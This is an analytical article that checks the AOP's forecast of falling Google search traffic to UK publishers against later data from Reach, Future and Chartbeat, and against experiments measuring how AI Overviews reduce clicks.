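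Nine quarters ending in June 2025 would run back to the spring of 2023, but only the last three would fall wholly after the British launch of AI Overviews. The data could therefore show the usual seasonal pattern fairly well but give little evidence of how fast traffic declines under AI search. An honest forecast would have given a wide range. It would also have projected news and other publishers separately, and accounted for how many searches produced an AI Overview, so that a single expansion of the feature by Google wasn't mistaken for a permanent trend.

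The AOP could have published its forecast sooner or used newer data. Its traffic data were more than a year old when the forecast appeared in Press Gazette, and four more quarters had ended since. Reeves says on the AOP's site that the organisation had been working on the subject "over the last year". Comparing visits in the first quarter of 2026 with those in the first quarter of 2025 would have covered the same season and used only data from after the launch of AI Overviews.

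Under the forecast, visits should be down by 25.5% in that comparison. The same year-on-year fall should apply to any other quarter on the path, so readers can test the forecast before 2027.

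## Has Google traffic followed the forecast since 2025?

The AOP has published no later figures for its eight publishing groups, so checking the 25.5% yearly fall requires figures from other publishers and measurement companies. The study also gives separate rates by type of publisher, at which Google traffic would fall 55% in a year for consumer and B2B publishers and 18.5% for news publishers.

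### Reach

Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and around 100 local titles, has lost traffic much faster than that. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*, gives a 55% fall in its Google referrals in the first half of 2026. Reach (2026) put the fall in pageviews on its own sites at 40%, in results that came out two days after the AOP's forecast. (The headline of PPC Land's *Reach halves dividend to 1.44p as Google referrals cut 55% of traffic* confuses the two. Reach lost 55% of its visits from Google, not 55% of all its traffic.)

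The drop was also sudden. Reach's pageviews fell by only 1% over the first nine months of 2025, according to InPublishing's *Reach releases latest trading update* (2025). They fell by 8% in the second half of that year, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Plunging Google Discover traffic hits Reach digital revenue*, and the 40% drop followed. A steady quarterly decline would not produce that sequence, which looks more like a large one-off loss over the winter.

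Reach's statements to investors since then partly support this. In May, Reach's *Q1 Trading update* (2026) described Google referrals as "materially lower" and still falling during the first quarter, but mentioned signs that audiences were stabilising. By July, Reach was saying pageviews had stabilised in the second quarter. Its October update is less encouraging. Daily Business' *Reach seeks new income sources as revenue falls* (2026) reports continuing disruption to referrals and a lower audience on Reach's sites, and CNA's *Daily Mirror publisher Reach hit by Google traffic slump* puts the third-quarter fall in digital revenue at more than 20%. Neither gives a number for pageviews. If pageviews dropped over the winter and then stayed level, they would still be far below the previous year's until early 2027, so a bad third quarter doesn't show that the decline resumed.

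The 55% appears to cover all visits from Google, including those from the Discover feed, so it doesn't directly test a forecast about search. Discover can send publishers far more visits than search does. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* covers an analysis of more than 400 news publishers by NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results. Discover supplied about 68% of their Google traffic and ordinary web search 27%.

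Suppose Reach got 70% of its Google visits from Discover and 30% from search. If Discover visits halved, search visits must have fallen by two thirds to produce the overall 55% fall. If search visits fell by the forecast's 25.5%, Discover visits must have fallen by 68%. The published figures are consistent with both cases.

Discover may not have been the whole problem. In the second half of 2025, Reach's Discover referrals fell by almost 50% while its pageviews fell by only 8%. Unless other sources grew, Discover brought in at most about a sixth of Reach's pageviews, and losing all of those would not produce a 40% fall. Either search traffic also fell sharply, or fewer readers came by other routes.

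Reach may be a poor guide to the rest of the industry. In June 2026, Prolific North's *Reach's Northern giants suffer steep audience falls* reported "dramatic" declines at some of the biggest regional news brands, but significant growth at several titles owned by Newsquest, a rival regional publisher. These figures cover total audiences, so they don't show what happened to search traffic. But both companies publish local news and rely on the same search engine, so something particular to Reach probably made its losses worse.

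### Future and other British publishers

Future publishes specialist magazines and websites such as TechRadar and Marie Claire, so the 55% yardstick for consumer and B2B publishers fits it better. Its traffic losses have grown steadily. Sessions on its consumer websites fell by 10% in the year to September 2025, according to Tobitt's *Future takes action on 'Google Zero' as revenue declines* (2025). Press Gazette's *Future reveals it is still heavily reliant on Google* gives a 15% fall in website sessions for the six months to March 2026, and MarketBeat's *Future H2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) gives a 21% fall for the full year to September 2026. If the previous year's traffic was spread evenly, sessions in the second six months were down by about 27%.

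Future's chief executive, Kevin Li Ying, had predicted that the effect of Google's changes would level out in 2026, but by the spring he expected "continued decline rather than stabilisation of trends", as Ponsford (2026) reported in *Future share price plummets after warning Google traffic loss has worsened*.

These sessions come from every source, and Li Ying says 27% of them came from Google Search in the year to September 2025. A 25.5% fall in search visits would therefore have reduced Future's total by about 7%, and a 55% fall by about 15%. The total actually fell by 21%, so other traffic must have fallen too unless search visits dropped by more than three quarters. Ponsford mentions changes to Discover that favoured YouTube and X over publishers. Future's figures are compatible with the forecast, but also with a much steeper fall in search traffic. They also cover more than Britain,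 since Future earns about twice as much from digital advertising in the US as in the UK.

In its profit-margin forecast for the year to September 2027, Future assumes that sessions will fall by another 40%. The AOP's forecast ends in the same quarter. If the assumption is right, Future's total sessions will have dropped to 47% of their level two years earlier, a bigger loss than if only search traffic had halved. But this is a planning assumption, and companies have reason to choose cautious ones when setting targets for investors.

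Part of Future's decline came before AI Overviews. ChannelNews' *Tech Publisher Future Posts A$451m Loss Sells B2B Arm* (2026) gives 193 million monthly sessions in September 2026, down from a peak of 475 million in March 2022. Future's earlier results imply an average of about 352 million in the year to September 2024, already about a quarter below that peak, and AI Overviews had only just reached Britain by then. (This assumes that the totals in those results are monthly averages, as their size suggests.)

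Press Gazette used Ipsos audience data to calculate a weighted fall of 26% in traffic to British news sites in the year to May 2026. TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year* (2026) reports that none of the 20 leading sites grew. The 26% covers visits from all sources, so its closeness to the forecast path's 25.5% is a coincidence. Readers who type in an address or open a newsletter don't depend on Google, so search visits may well have fallen faster than the total. The weighting also gives the largest publishers, including Reach, the most influence.

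The Guardian did better, at least in 2025. Press Gazette's *Most leading UK news websites fell down Google rankings in 2025* (2025) reports that its UK audience that August was 21.6 million, down 0.9% on a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, the Guardian's score for visibility in Google's unpaid results fell 10%. A publisher can keep its monthly audience while losing search visits, because someone who visits once counts the same as someone who visits 30 times. Figures for search visits at the Guardian, the Daily Mail or Immediate are hard to find.

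### Chartbeat's worldwide network

Chartbeat's data are better suited to testing the forecast because they separate Google Search from Discover. The company counts pageviews on its clients' websites, most of which are news and media sites. Search Engine Journal (2026), citing Chartbeat's *2026 Publisher Playbook*, reports that pageviews from Google Search fell by 21.9% in the year to July 2025 and by 40.2% in the year to July 2026.

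Spread evenly, those falls come to 6.0% and 12.1% a quarter. The earlier rate is fairly close to the AOP's 7.1%, which makes the AOP's measurement look less like a fluke, but the later rate is much faster. A publisher whose search traffic matched the network's would have had about 52% of its early 2025 traffic in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 64% on the forecast path. If its traffic kept falling at 40.2% a year, it would drop below half in the fourth quarter of 2026, three quarters ahead of the forecast.

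There is some doubt about what the yearly figures measure. Chartbeat doesn't say whether they refer to the number of pageviews from Google Search or to its share of all pageviews. It does say that the share went from about 9% in July 2024 to 5% in July 2026, a relative drop of nearly 46%. The two yearly falls compound to 53%:

1 − (1 − 0.219) × (1 − 0.402) = 0.53

If both sets of figures were shares, they should match. If the yearly falls are in counts, a fall of about 14% in total pageviews across the network over the two years would explain the gap. The Discover figures imply almost exactly the same fall in total pageviews, since Discover's yearly falls of 6.6% and 34.3% compound to 39%, while its share fell by 28.4%. So the yearly figures are probably counts, which the AOP's forecast also requires.

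A 14% drop in total pageviews is larger than Chartbeat's annual averages suggest. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports a 6% fall between 2024 and 2025, and the *Playbook* reports a further 3% since then. But July 2024 is a high starting point because it was an unusually busy month for news, with a British general election and an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

Chartbeat's other figures show the same problem. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a 33% fall in Google search referrals in the year to November 2025, but only a 21% fall since May 2023. Search traffic must have grown by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of the US presidential election, so some of the 33% fall was a return to normal. The election can't account for most of it, though, because Chartbeat also found a 34% fall in Google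 Search pageviews between December 2024 and December 2025.

Chartbeat notes that the decline was steepest after the middle of 2025, just after the AOP's data end. It may have slowed since. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* (2026) puts Google Search at 5.8% of Chartbeat's pageviews in early February 2026. The share was about 5% in July, which implies a fall of roughly 8% a quarter. Rounding makes this rate very approximate, but it is lower than the quarterly average of 12.1% for the whole year.

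Other sources have partly made up for the loss. Between July 2024 and July 2026, direct visits rose from 13.5% to 15.9% of Chartbeat's pageviews, and visits from links shared in private messages and similar channels rose from 7.1% to 11.3%. The *Playbook* attributes only 0.01% of traffic to chatbots and says their referrals declined in 2026.

### Europe and other regions

The worldwide figures may exaggerate the loss in Britain. Press Gazette reported that Chartbeat recorded a 17% fall in Europe in the year to November 2025, compared with 38% in the US. At 17% a year, traffic would not halve until the fourth quarter of 2028. If European publishers kept losing search traffic about half as fast as the whole network, the 40.2% worldwide fall in the latest year would mean a fall of roughly 20% in Europe.

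That is a big assumption, and the Ipsos figures give a reason to doubt it. The same analysis found that total visits to news sites fell 26% in Britain but only 13% in the US, which is the opposite order. "Europe" also includes many countries where Google introduced its AI features at different times, and Britain may not be typical of them.

More recent regional data are available only as shares of pageviews. Search Engine Journal (2026) reported in October that search engines supplied 12% of pageviews at North American publishers in Chartbeat's report for the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. In Central Asia, the share fell from 53% to 33%. Africa was the only one of ten regions where it rose, from 41% to 46%. The share therefore fell throughout Europe, but the article gives no European percentages. Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the second quarter of 2026*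 (2026) lists Southern Europe's fall as one of the steepest of any region, at 5% in a single quarter, which probably means five percentage points.

The North American figures also show the decline slowing. The share fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 16% in the fourth, then to 13% by the second quarter of 2026 and 12% in the third. More than half of the year's loss came in one quarter. If British publishers followed a similar pattern, their year-on-year falls would be large until late 2026 and then shrink, because the comparison would no longer include that quarter's drop.

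These regional shares combine all search engines and may also include Discover, which Chartbeat has often counted as search. Counting it that way can completely hide a decline in ordinary search. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* uses Chartbeat data for 565 American and British news publishers. Search, including Discover, supplied 19% of their traffic in July 2025, little changed since 2019, but only because Discover had grown while ordinary search shrank.

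### Large and small publishers

According to Chartbeat figures that Axios published in March 2026, large sites lost 22% of their search traffic, far less than smaller sites did. Axios gave the period as two years. If that is right, large sites lost about 12% a year, less than half the forecast rate. At that rate, they would not lose half their search traffic until late 2030.

But Chartbeat's own report labels the same figures "YoY Change in Search", which means they cover one year. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) repeats them without giving a period. If large sites lost 22% of their search traffic in one year, the decline was only slightly slower than forecast, and at that rate their traffic would halve in the first quarter of 2028.

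Chartbeat's other numbers fit a one-year period fairly well. The "search" in this report includes Discover, and Chartbeat says that pageviews from Google Search fell by 34% over 2025 and those from Discover by 16%. In early February 2026, Discover supplied about two and a half times as many pageviews as Google Search. Combining the two falls in those proportions gives an overall fall of about 22% for the whole network in one year. Large sites presumably generate most of the network's pageviews, so their figure should be close to that. The period could still be two years, since combined traffic from Search and Discover might have changed little during 2024.

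Either way, the 22% fall probably understates the loss of ordinary search visits at large sites, because Discover traffic fell by less than search traffic over that period. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it first appears.

### Which figures are comparable?

The table compares the forecast path with the main figures reported since.

| Source | Publishers | Period | What it counts | Yearly change | Organic search only? |
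|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves (forecast path) | Eight large UK groups | From Q1 2025 | Visits from Google Search | −25.5% (projected) | Yes |
| Tobitt | Reach | First half of 2026 | Visits from Google | −55% | No, appears to include Discover |
| Reach | Reach | First half of 2026 | Pageviews from all sources | −40% | No |
| MarketBeat | Future | Year to September 2026 | Sessions from all sources | −21% | No |
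| TechCentral.ie | UK news sites | Year to May 2026 | Visits from all sources | −26% | No |
| Press Gazette | Chartbeat clients in Europe | Year to November 2025 | Visits from Google Search | −17% | Yes |
| Tobitt | Chartbeat clients worldwide | Year to November 2025 | Visits from Google Search | −33% | Yes |
| Search Engine Journal | Chartbeat clients worldwide | Year to July 2025 | Google Search, probably pageviews | −21.9% | Yes |
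| Search Engine Journal | Chartbeat clients worldwide | Year to July 2026 | Google Search, probably pageviews | −40.2% | Yes |
| Search Engine Journal | Chartbeat clients in North America | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | Share of pageviews from search engines | −43% | No, all search engines |
| Axios; Chartbeat | Large Chartbeat clients worldwide | One or two years to early 2026 | Search, including Discover | −22% or −12% | No |

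Only the four Chartbeat rows marked "Yes" measure roughly what the AOP measured, and none covers the same publishers. The European row is the closest geographically, but it ends in November 2025 and includes publishers of all sizes. The row for the year to July 2026 is the most recent, but it covers the whole world, and the US probably lowers its figure.

If the European rate had continued, search traffic in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 76% of its early 2025 level. At the worldwide rates, it would be about 52%. The forecast path is at 64%, about halfway between the two, so the evidence so far is consistent with the forecast but much too imprecise to confirm it.

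## How much of the fall do AI answers cause?

Traffic figures alone can't show why traffic fell, because lower rankings or weaker demand would also reduce visits from Google. The first question is whether a person making a given search would have clicked a link if the page had shown no AI answer.

### Hiding AI Overviews from searchers

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University tested this with a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January and February 2026 they tracked 1,065 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had planned for about 1,500, according to their pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

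Participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, with an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group, of 396 people, used Google as normal. For the second, of 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

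Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people using Google normally made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, while people whose Overviews were hidden made 0.61, so an Overview reduced clicks by about 38%. It also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that produced no Overview, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 per search), so the extension itself doesn't seem to have changed how people searched.

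A June revision of the paper puts the cut at 39.8% and the share of searches with an Overview at 41%, according to PPC Land. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the two groups after the first two weeks and got consistent results.

*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) presents the experiment as the evidence that a US judge found lacking in 2025, when he declined to give publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products. The headline reports a 40% cut in clicks, but that figure applies only to searches that show an Overview. Across all searches, people made 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of 19%. The fall is about 16% after removing a small and probably accidental difference on searches that had no Overview anyway.

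The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, which reduced clicks by 47%. Overviews further down had no measurable effect. Google decides where to put them, so searches with an Overview at the top may differ in other ways from searches with one further down. When an Overview was at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 per search to 0.12. This particularly hurts large publishers, which have the most top rankings to lose.

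People whose Overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with Google, with both groups rating it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and for the quality of information. Agarwal warned in the interview with Seufert that people rated their experience only at the end of the two weeks, and might have forgotten small gains in convenience. A five-point scale could also easily miss a saving of a few seconds per search.

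PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the groups with and without Overviews in how long people stayed on a page or how often they went straight back to Google. The visits that publishers lose therefore seem to be much like the ones they keep. Google has argued that the clicks people still make after seeing an Overview are of higher quality, but if Overviews mainly removed worthless clicks, the group without them should have made more short, aimless visits.

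People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search and rated Google about a point lower. Many dropped out or installed tools to get around the change, so those who remained were no longer a random sample. Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

Wang, Gleason and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, ran a similar week-long experiment on 1,100 people. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* reports that hiding Overviews again increased clicks, with no detectable harm to users' experience. But Google changed the code of its results page partway through, and the browser extension that hid Overviews stopped recognising them. It hid only 51% of them overall, so the experiment is better evidence that Overviews reduce clicks than of how much they reduce them.

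### What people do and what they say they would do

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers March 2025, which falls in the first of the AOP's two quarters. Pew, an American research organisation, analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults who had agreed to let it track their browsing. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary. When there was a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on another 1%.

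Clicks on ordinary results were 47% lower on pages with a summary. The difference is 40% if clicks inside the summary are included. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks anywhere on the page, so their figure should be compared with the 40%, and the two are almost identical. The close match must be partly luck, since Pew rounds its percentages. Overall click rates also differ widely between the studies. In the experiment, half of searches without an Overview led to an outside website, compared with 15% in Pew's study.

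Pew's study is observational, so the researchers didn't control who saw an AI summary. Searches of one or two words produced a summary 8% of the time, compared with 53% for searches of ten words or more. Someone who types "BBC News" wants to visit a website, but someone who asks when the clocks change may not click anything even without AI. Comparing searches with and without summaries could therefore exaggerate the effect of the summaries.

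The experiment lets us check how serious this problem is. Among people using Google normally, searches with an Overview got 40% fewer clicks than searches without one. Randomly hiding Overviews showed that they reduced clicks by 38%. The simple comparison therefore overstated the effect only slightly, at least in early 2026, which makes Pew's result more believable than observational results often are.

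The AOP's Ipsos survey points to an effect less than half as large as the one Agarwal and Sen measured. In the survey, 41% of people said they would click a news or media link on an ordinary results page, compared with 34% on a page with an AI Overview, a fall of about 17%. Reeves gives the fall as 18%, presumably from unrounded figures.

People are not very good at predicting what they will click. In a survey, they look at the page because someone asked them to and may want to seem like careful readers, whereas in ordinary life they are often in a hurry and stop when they have an answer. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) covers an American survey in which 13.3% of people claimed to click a website link every time they saw an Overview. If that were true, and they searched as often as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks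 on 13% of pages with a summary, but Pew recorded clicks on only 9% from everybody.

Exaggeration affects the AOP's 18% only if people exaggerate by different proportions for different kinds of page. The experiment suggests they do, perhaps because they underestimate how often an answer at the top stops them from reading further. The survey's scope may also matter. Buttle says it covered the kinds of search most important to UK publishers, whereas the American studies covered all searches and clicks to any website. In Pew's data, only 5% of the links in ordinary results went to news sites.

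Reeves also doesn't say how many of the 1,000 people surveyed saw each kind of page. If 500 people saw an ordinary page and a different 500 saw an Overview, the seven-point gap between the two groups would have a margin of error of about six points. The three-point gap between Overviews and AI Mode, which scored 37%, could then easily be due to chance.

Both the survey and the experiment suggest that AI answers reduce clicks more among older people. In the Ipsos survey, a fifth of people aged about 25 to 34 said they would definitely need to click a media link, compared with 8% of those aged 55 and over. Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews reduced clicks more among people older than 37, the median age in their sample. Publishers with older readers may therefore lose more clicks than average.

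### From one search to a publisher's traffic

A simple model connects these results to a publisher's total visits from search:

traffic = searches × usual click rate × (1 − *s* × *d*)

Here *s* is the share of searches that show an AI answer, and *d* is the proportion by which clicks fall when one appears. If half of all searches show an AI answer and each one reduces clicks by 40%, traffic falls by 20%.

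The table applies the model to several estimates of *d*, with traffic without AI answers set at 100. The 12% column uses the share of tracked UK mobile searches on which the Daily Mail saw Overviews, and the next two columns use the American shares from Pew and from the revised experiment.

| Cut in clicks (*d*) | Source | *s* = 12% | *s* = 18% | *s* = 41% | *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
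| 18% | Ipsos survey | 98 | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| 40% | Agarwal and Sen | 95 | 93 | 84 | 60 |
| 47% | Pew, ordinary results only | 94 | 92 | 81 | 53 |

Even if every search showed an AI Overview, the Overviews would not halve traffic on any of the estimates. The AOP's own estimate is a fall of 18%. Pew's is 47%, and it would be smaller if it counted clicks on links inside the summary.

Some estimates of *d* are higher. Ahrefs, which makes software for tracking search rankings, put the loss for top-ranking pages at 58% in February 2026, PPC Land reports. At that rate, traffic would halve once Overviews appeared on 86% of searches. But the figure covers only the top result and doesn't come from a randomised test. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, has reported falls of nearly 90% for certain searches, according to Search Engine Journal. Those are probably among its worst cases, and a publisher's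 total includes many searches that show no Overview.

Real Wikipedia traffic provides a rough check on the model. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, compared search visits to English articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles in the months before and after the US launch of Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* reports that they now estimate a loss of about 5% for the English edition. They estimated about 15% in an earlier version of the paper, which used pageviews.

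Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the US. If the whole loss occurred there, US search visits fell by 12% to 14%. With *d* at 40%, Overviews would have to appear on roughly a third of the searches that lead to Wikipedia, which is plausible for an encyclopedia. Google objects that Wikipedia's data combine all search engines. Yoganarasimhan replies that the other engines supply little of the traffic.

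The table measures losses from a world without AI answers, but the AOP's forecast starts in the first quarter of 2025, when Overviews already existed. In the US, they spread from 18% of searches in March 2025 to 41% in early 2026, if the samples from Pew and the experiment are comparable. If traffic without AI answers is 100 and *d* is 40%, this spread takes traffic from 93 to 84, a fall of about 10%. The AOP's forecast falls by 25.5% over those four quarters. AI Overviews would then cause about two fifths of that fall, assuming they spread as quickly on the searches that lead to British publishers.

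AI answers probably didn't cause most of the fall in newspapers' search traffic. If the Daily Mail's 12% is typical, AI Overviews have reduced news publishers' search visits by about 5% in total, and some of that loss came before 2025. The share must be much higher for publishers of recipes or gadget advice.

The fall that the AOP measured is even harder to explain by Overviews alone. If each Overview reduces clicks by 40%, Google would have had to add Overviews to about another 17% of the searches that lead to these publishers to reduce visits by 7.1% in one quarter. In the US, the share of searches with Overviews took most of a year to rise by 23 percentage points. Even a 40% cut in clicks on every cooking search would not fully explain the 54% fall in visits to food and drink guides.

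If Google put an Overview on every search by late 2027, traffic would be 35% lower than in early 2025. A halving would still need a further 23% fall from other causes, such as fewer searches or lower rankings. If coverage stayed at 41%, those causes would have to reduce traffic by 45%. A larger *d* could also lead to a halving, most obviously if many people moved to AI Mode. But even in the experiment's AI Mode group, clicks per search were only 44% lower than with no AI answers.

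The model's one important weakness is that it treats *d* as fixed, though nobody has measured the effect of Overviews on the same people for longer than a few weeks. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past Overviews, which would shrink the cut in clicks. They might equally come to trust Overviews more, which could enlarge it.

### Rankings, chatbots and the demand for news

Google's rankings affect the usual click rate, because people click the first result much more often than the sixth. Sistrix, a company that tracks rankings, gives each website a score for its visibility in Google's unpaid results. More than two thirds of the biggest news sites in the UK lost visibility in the year to October 2026, as Press Gazette reported. The largest changes were these:

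| Site | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | 32.17 | 9.99 | −69% |
| BBC News | 41.80 | 20.35 | −51% |
| New York Times | 58.09 | 38.23 | −34% |
| Guardian | 236.88 | 216.86 | −8% |
| Money Saving Expert | 81.82 | 94.14 | +15% |
| The Times | 12.58 | 17.78 | +41% |
| Substack | 13.48 | 27.94 | +107% |

The Daily Mail could have lost a lot of search visits in spring 2026 for a reason unconnected with AI. That April it moved its website from dailymail.co.uk to dailymail.com, and the table compares the old address with the new one. Barry Adams, who advises news publishers on search, told Press Gazette that Google ties a publisher's place in its news features to its web address. The Mail seems to have dropped out of those features and then returned within months, though recovery usually takes up to two years.

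Adams thinks the other large falls are "likely due to Google's focus on greater diversity in its results", which gives smaller sites more of the top positions. This could reduce traffic to most leading publishers at once, much as AI answers would. But it doesn't quite fit Chartbeat's figures, in which small publishers lost a larger share of their search traffic than big ones. Perhaps the sites that gained were mostly outside Chartbeat's network, such as Substack newsletters. A small site may also gain little from a higher ranking if an AI Overview appears above it.

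The scores measure visibility, so the BBC did not necessarily lose half its visits. They also leave out Google's Top Stories boxes, where readers find much of the day's news. And the comparison begins in October 2025, so the drop it shows came too late to explain the 7.1%. But anyone who checks the AOP's forecast against 2026 traffic will count losses from lower rankings along with losses from AI answers.

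Some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* describes a Bocconi University study of desktop browsing in US households between October 2024 and July 2025. Households that gained access to ChatGPT's search feature made 9.4% fewer ordinary searches than similar households without it, and the gap reached 17% after 20 weeks. When the researchers compared people who gained access at different times, the fall averaged 4.9%. The 9.4% figure may partly reflect the kind of people who take up AI early.

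Visits from search engines to news sites fell by 13.4% in the households with access, though the researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused all of this. If a third of searchers behaved like those households, publishers would lose 4% to 5% of their search visits. Some people had already changed their habits by early 2025, so the additional loss since then is probably smaller. Even the full amount, added to the 10% from Overviews, gives a fall of about 14% in a year, a little over half the yearly fall that the forecast requires.

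Very few people have stopped using Google altogether. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that 95% of ChatGPT users also visited Google in May 2026. That figure includes anyone who searched even once, so people could still be searching much less.

Demand for news is the hardest cause to measure, because there is no record of the searches people don't make. It varies, as the busy election year of 2024 showed, but it doesn't seem to have collapsed. Total pageviews across Chartbeat's network fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, while pageviews from Google Search fell by about a third over 2025. If the only cause were that people had lost interest in the news, visits from other sources should have fallen about as fast.

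### Google's answer to publishers

Google denies that its AI features have greatly reduced traffic to websites. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total organic clicks from Google Search had been "relatively stable year-over-year". The fuller text in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* adds that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" (those after which people don't quickly return to the results) than a year earlier. Reid blamed reports of dramatic declines on poor methods, isolated examples and traffic changes that came before the AI features. According to PPC Land, Google also dismissed Pew's study as having a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

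Reid's statement could be true even if publishers are right about their losses, because it covers clicks to all websites, including shops, forums and Google-owned YouTube. Critics told Press Gazette that any stability mostly benefits large platforms such as Reddit and YouTube. The total also depends on how much people search. In the model, an 11% rise in searches would fully offset the clicks lost as Overviews spread from 18% to 41%, and Reid says people are searching more than ever.

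Agarwal and Sen found no sign that Overviews make people search more, but their estimate is imprecise. People with Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and people without them about 93. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anything from a tenth fewer searches to a fifth more. Total clicks are more informative because they include clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered an Overview, people made about 16 clicks to outside sites over the two weeks, compared with nearly 24 when the extension hid the Overviews, so any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks.

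Publishers answered Reid with their own figures, including DCN's median fall of 10% in Google referrals, and pointed out how little Google had disclosed. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* notes that Reid's post omits how many searches lead to a click and how many end on Google's own page. Reid didn't define "relatively stable" either, so it might cover a fall of 3% or 8%. The statement dates from August 2025, before the steepest losses Chartbeat recorded.

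Google has since started showing publishers how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode combined, ahead of the CMA's deadline of 3 December 2026. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports Google's claim that half of the sites appearing daily in AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall, which means the other half don't. The figure gives a tiny site the same weight as a national newspaper.

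An independent check of ten sites found an average click-through rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary search, according to International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Lily Ray, a search consultant, found rates of 13% to 21% on pages that an AI answer can't replace, such as free tools and logins. The rate was close to zero on definitions and "best of" lists. A software company and a magazine could therefore honestly report opposite conclusions about AI search.

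Google still doesn't show where a link appeared on the page. It also withholds individual searches, citing privacy. Chris Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media, told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that the data also don't cover the period before the AI features launched. "I don't think that's an accident," he said. A falling click-through rate doesn't prove that traffic is falling. On one of Dicker's sites, the rate has halved in a year, but the number of clicks has held up reasonably well because the site now appears in many more results.

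Publishers could try to measure the effect by opting out of Google's AI features, as the CMA now allows. One website that did so estimated that the features had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. But opting out removes only the publisher's own content from the Overview, which still appears with links to other sites and still takes clicks from the results below it. Measuring that loss requires hiding the whole Overview from some users, which Google could do for millions of people in Britain. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must already have run such tests internally.

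## What could speed up or slow the decline before the third quarter of 2027?

Most other forecasts of publishers' search traffic imply a slower decline than the AOP's 25.5% a year. But they start later, from traffic that had already fallen, so they differ from the AOP's forecast less than their annual rates suggest.

### Forecasts made in other ways

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries for its report on trends in 2026. According to the University of Oxford, they expect referrals from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, or about 17% a year, compounded. At the AOP's rate, the loss over three years would be 59%.

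None of the 280 respondents had to show a calculation, and their figure mixes countries at very different stages of Google's AI rollout. It also looks optimistic beside the report's own Chartbeat data, which show search traffic falling 33% in the year to November 2025. Three more years at that rate would reduce traffic by 70%, so the respondents expected the decline to slow to about half that speed. Perhaps they thought the worst was over, or most of them hadn't seen losses that large on their own sites.

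A large lifestyle publisher built its forecast around AI Mode. Its head of search described the model anonymously in Digiday's *How publishers are modeling*, published after Google's developer conference in May 2026. The team tracks how often AI Mode appears in search results each month and estimates the effect on each of the company's titles over three years. It caps AI Mode at about 80% of searches, since some short queries won't need an AI answer. In the slower of the model's two versions, AI Mode reaches that cap by the end of 2027.

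The publisher expects to lose another 30% to 40% of its Google traffic "over the next few years". Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests a somewhat smaller loss. People sent to AI Mode clicked 44% less often than people who saw no AI answers. If AI Mode handled 80% of searches and the rest had no AI answer, traffic would be about 35% lower than in a world without AI answers. AI Overviews at their early 2026 level had already cut traffic by about 16%, so the further fall would be about 23%. For the further fall to reach 30% to 40%, AI Mode would have to remove between 52% and 62% of clicks wherever it appears. The publisher's team also allows for people who leave Google for ChatGPT, which could account for part of the difference.

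An executive at a business publisher told Digiday that the company projects its Google traffic from the trend of the past two years. This is the AOP's method applied to much more data, which includes every season twice. The executive still called the forecast "a discipline exercise", because the team couldn't agree on how soon search traffic might disappear.

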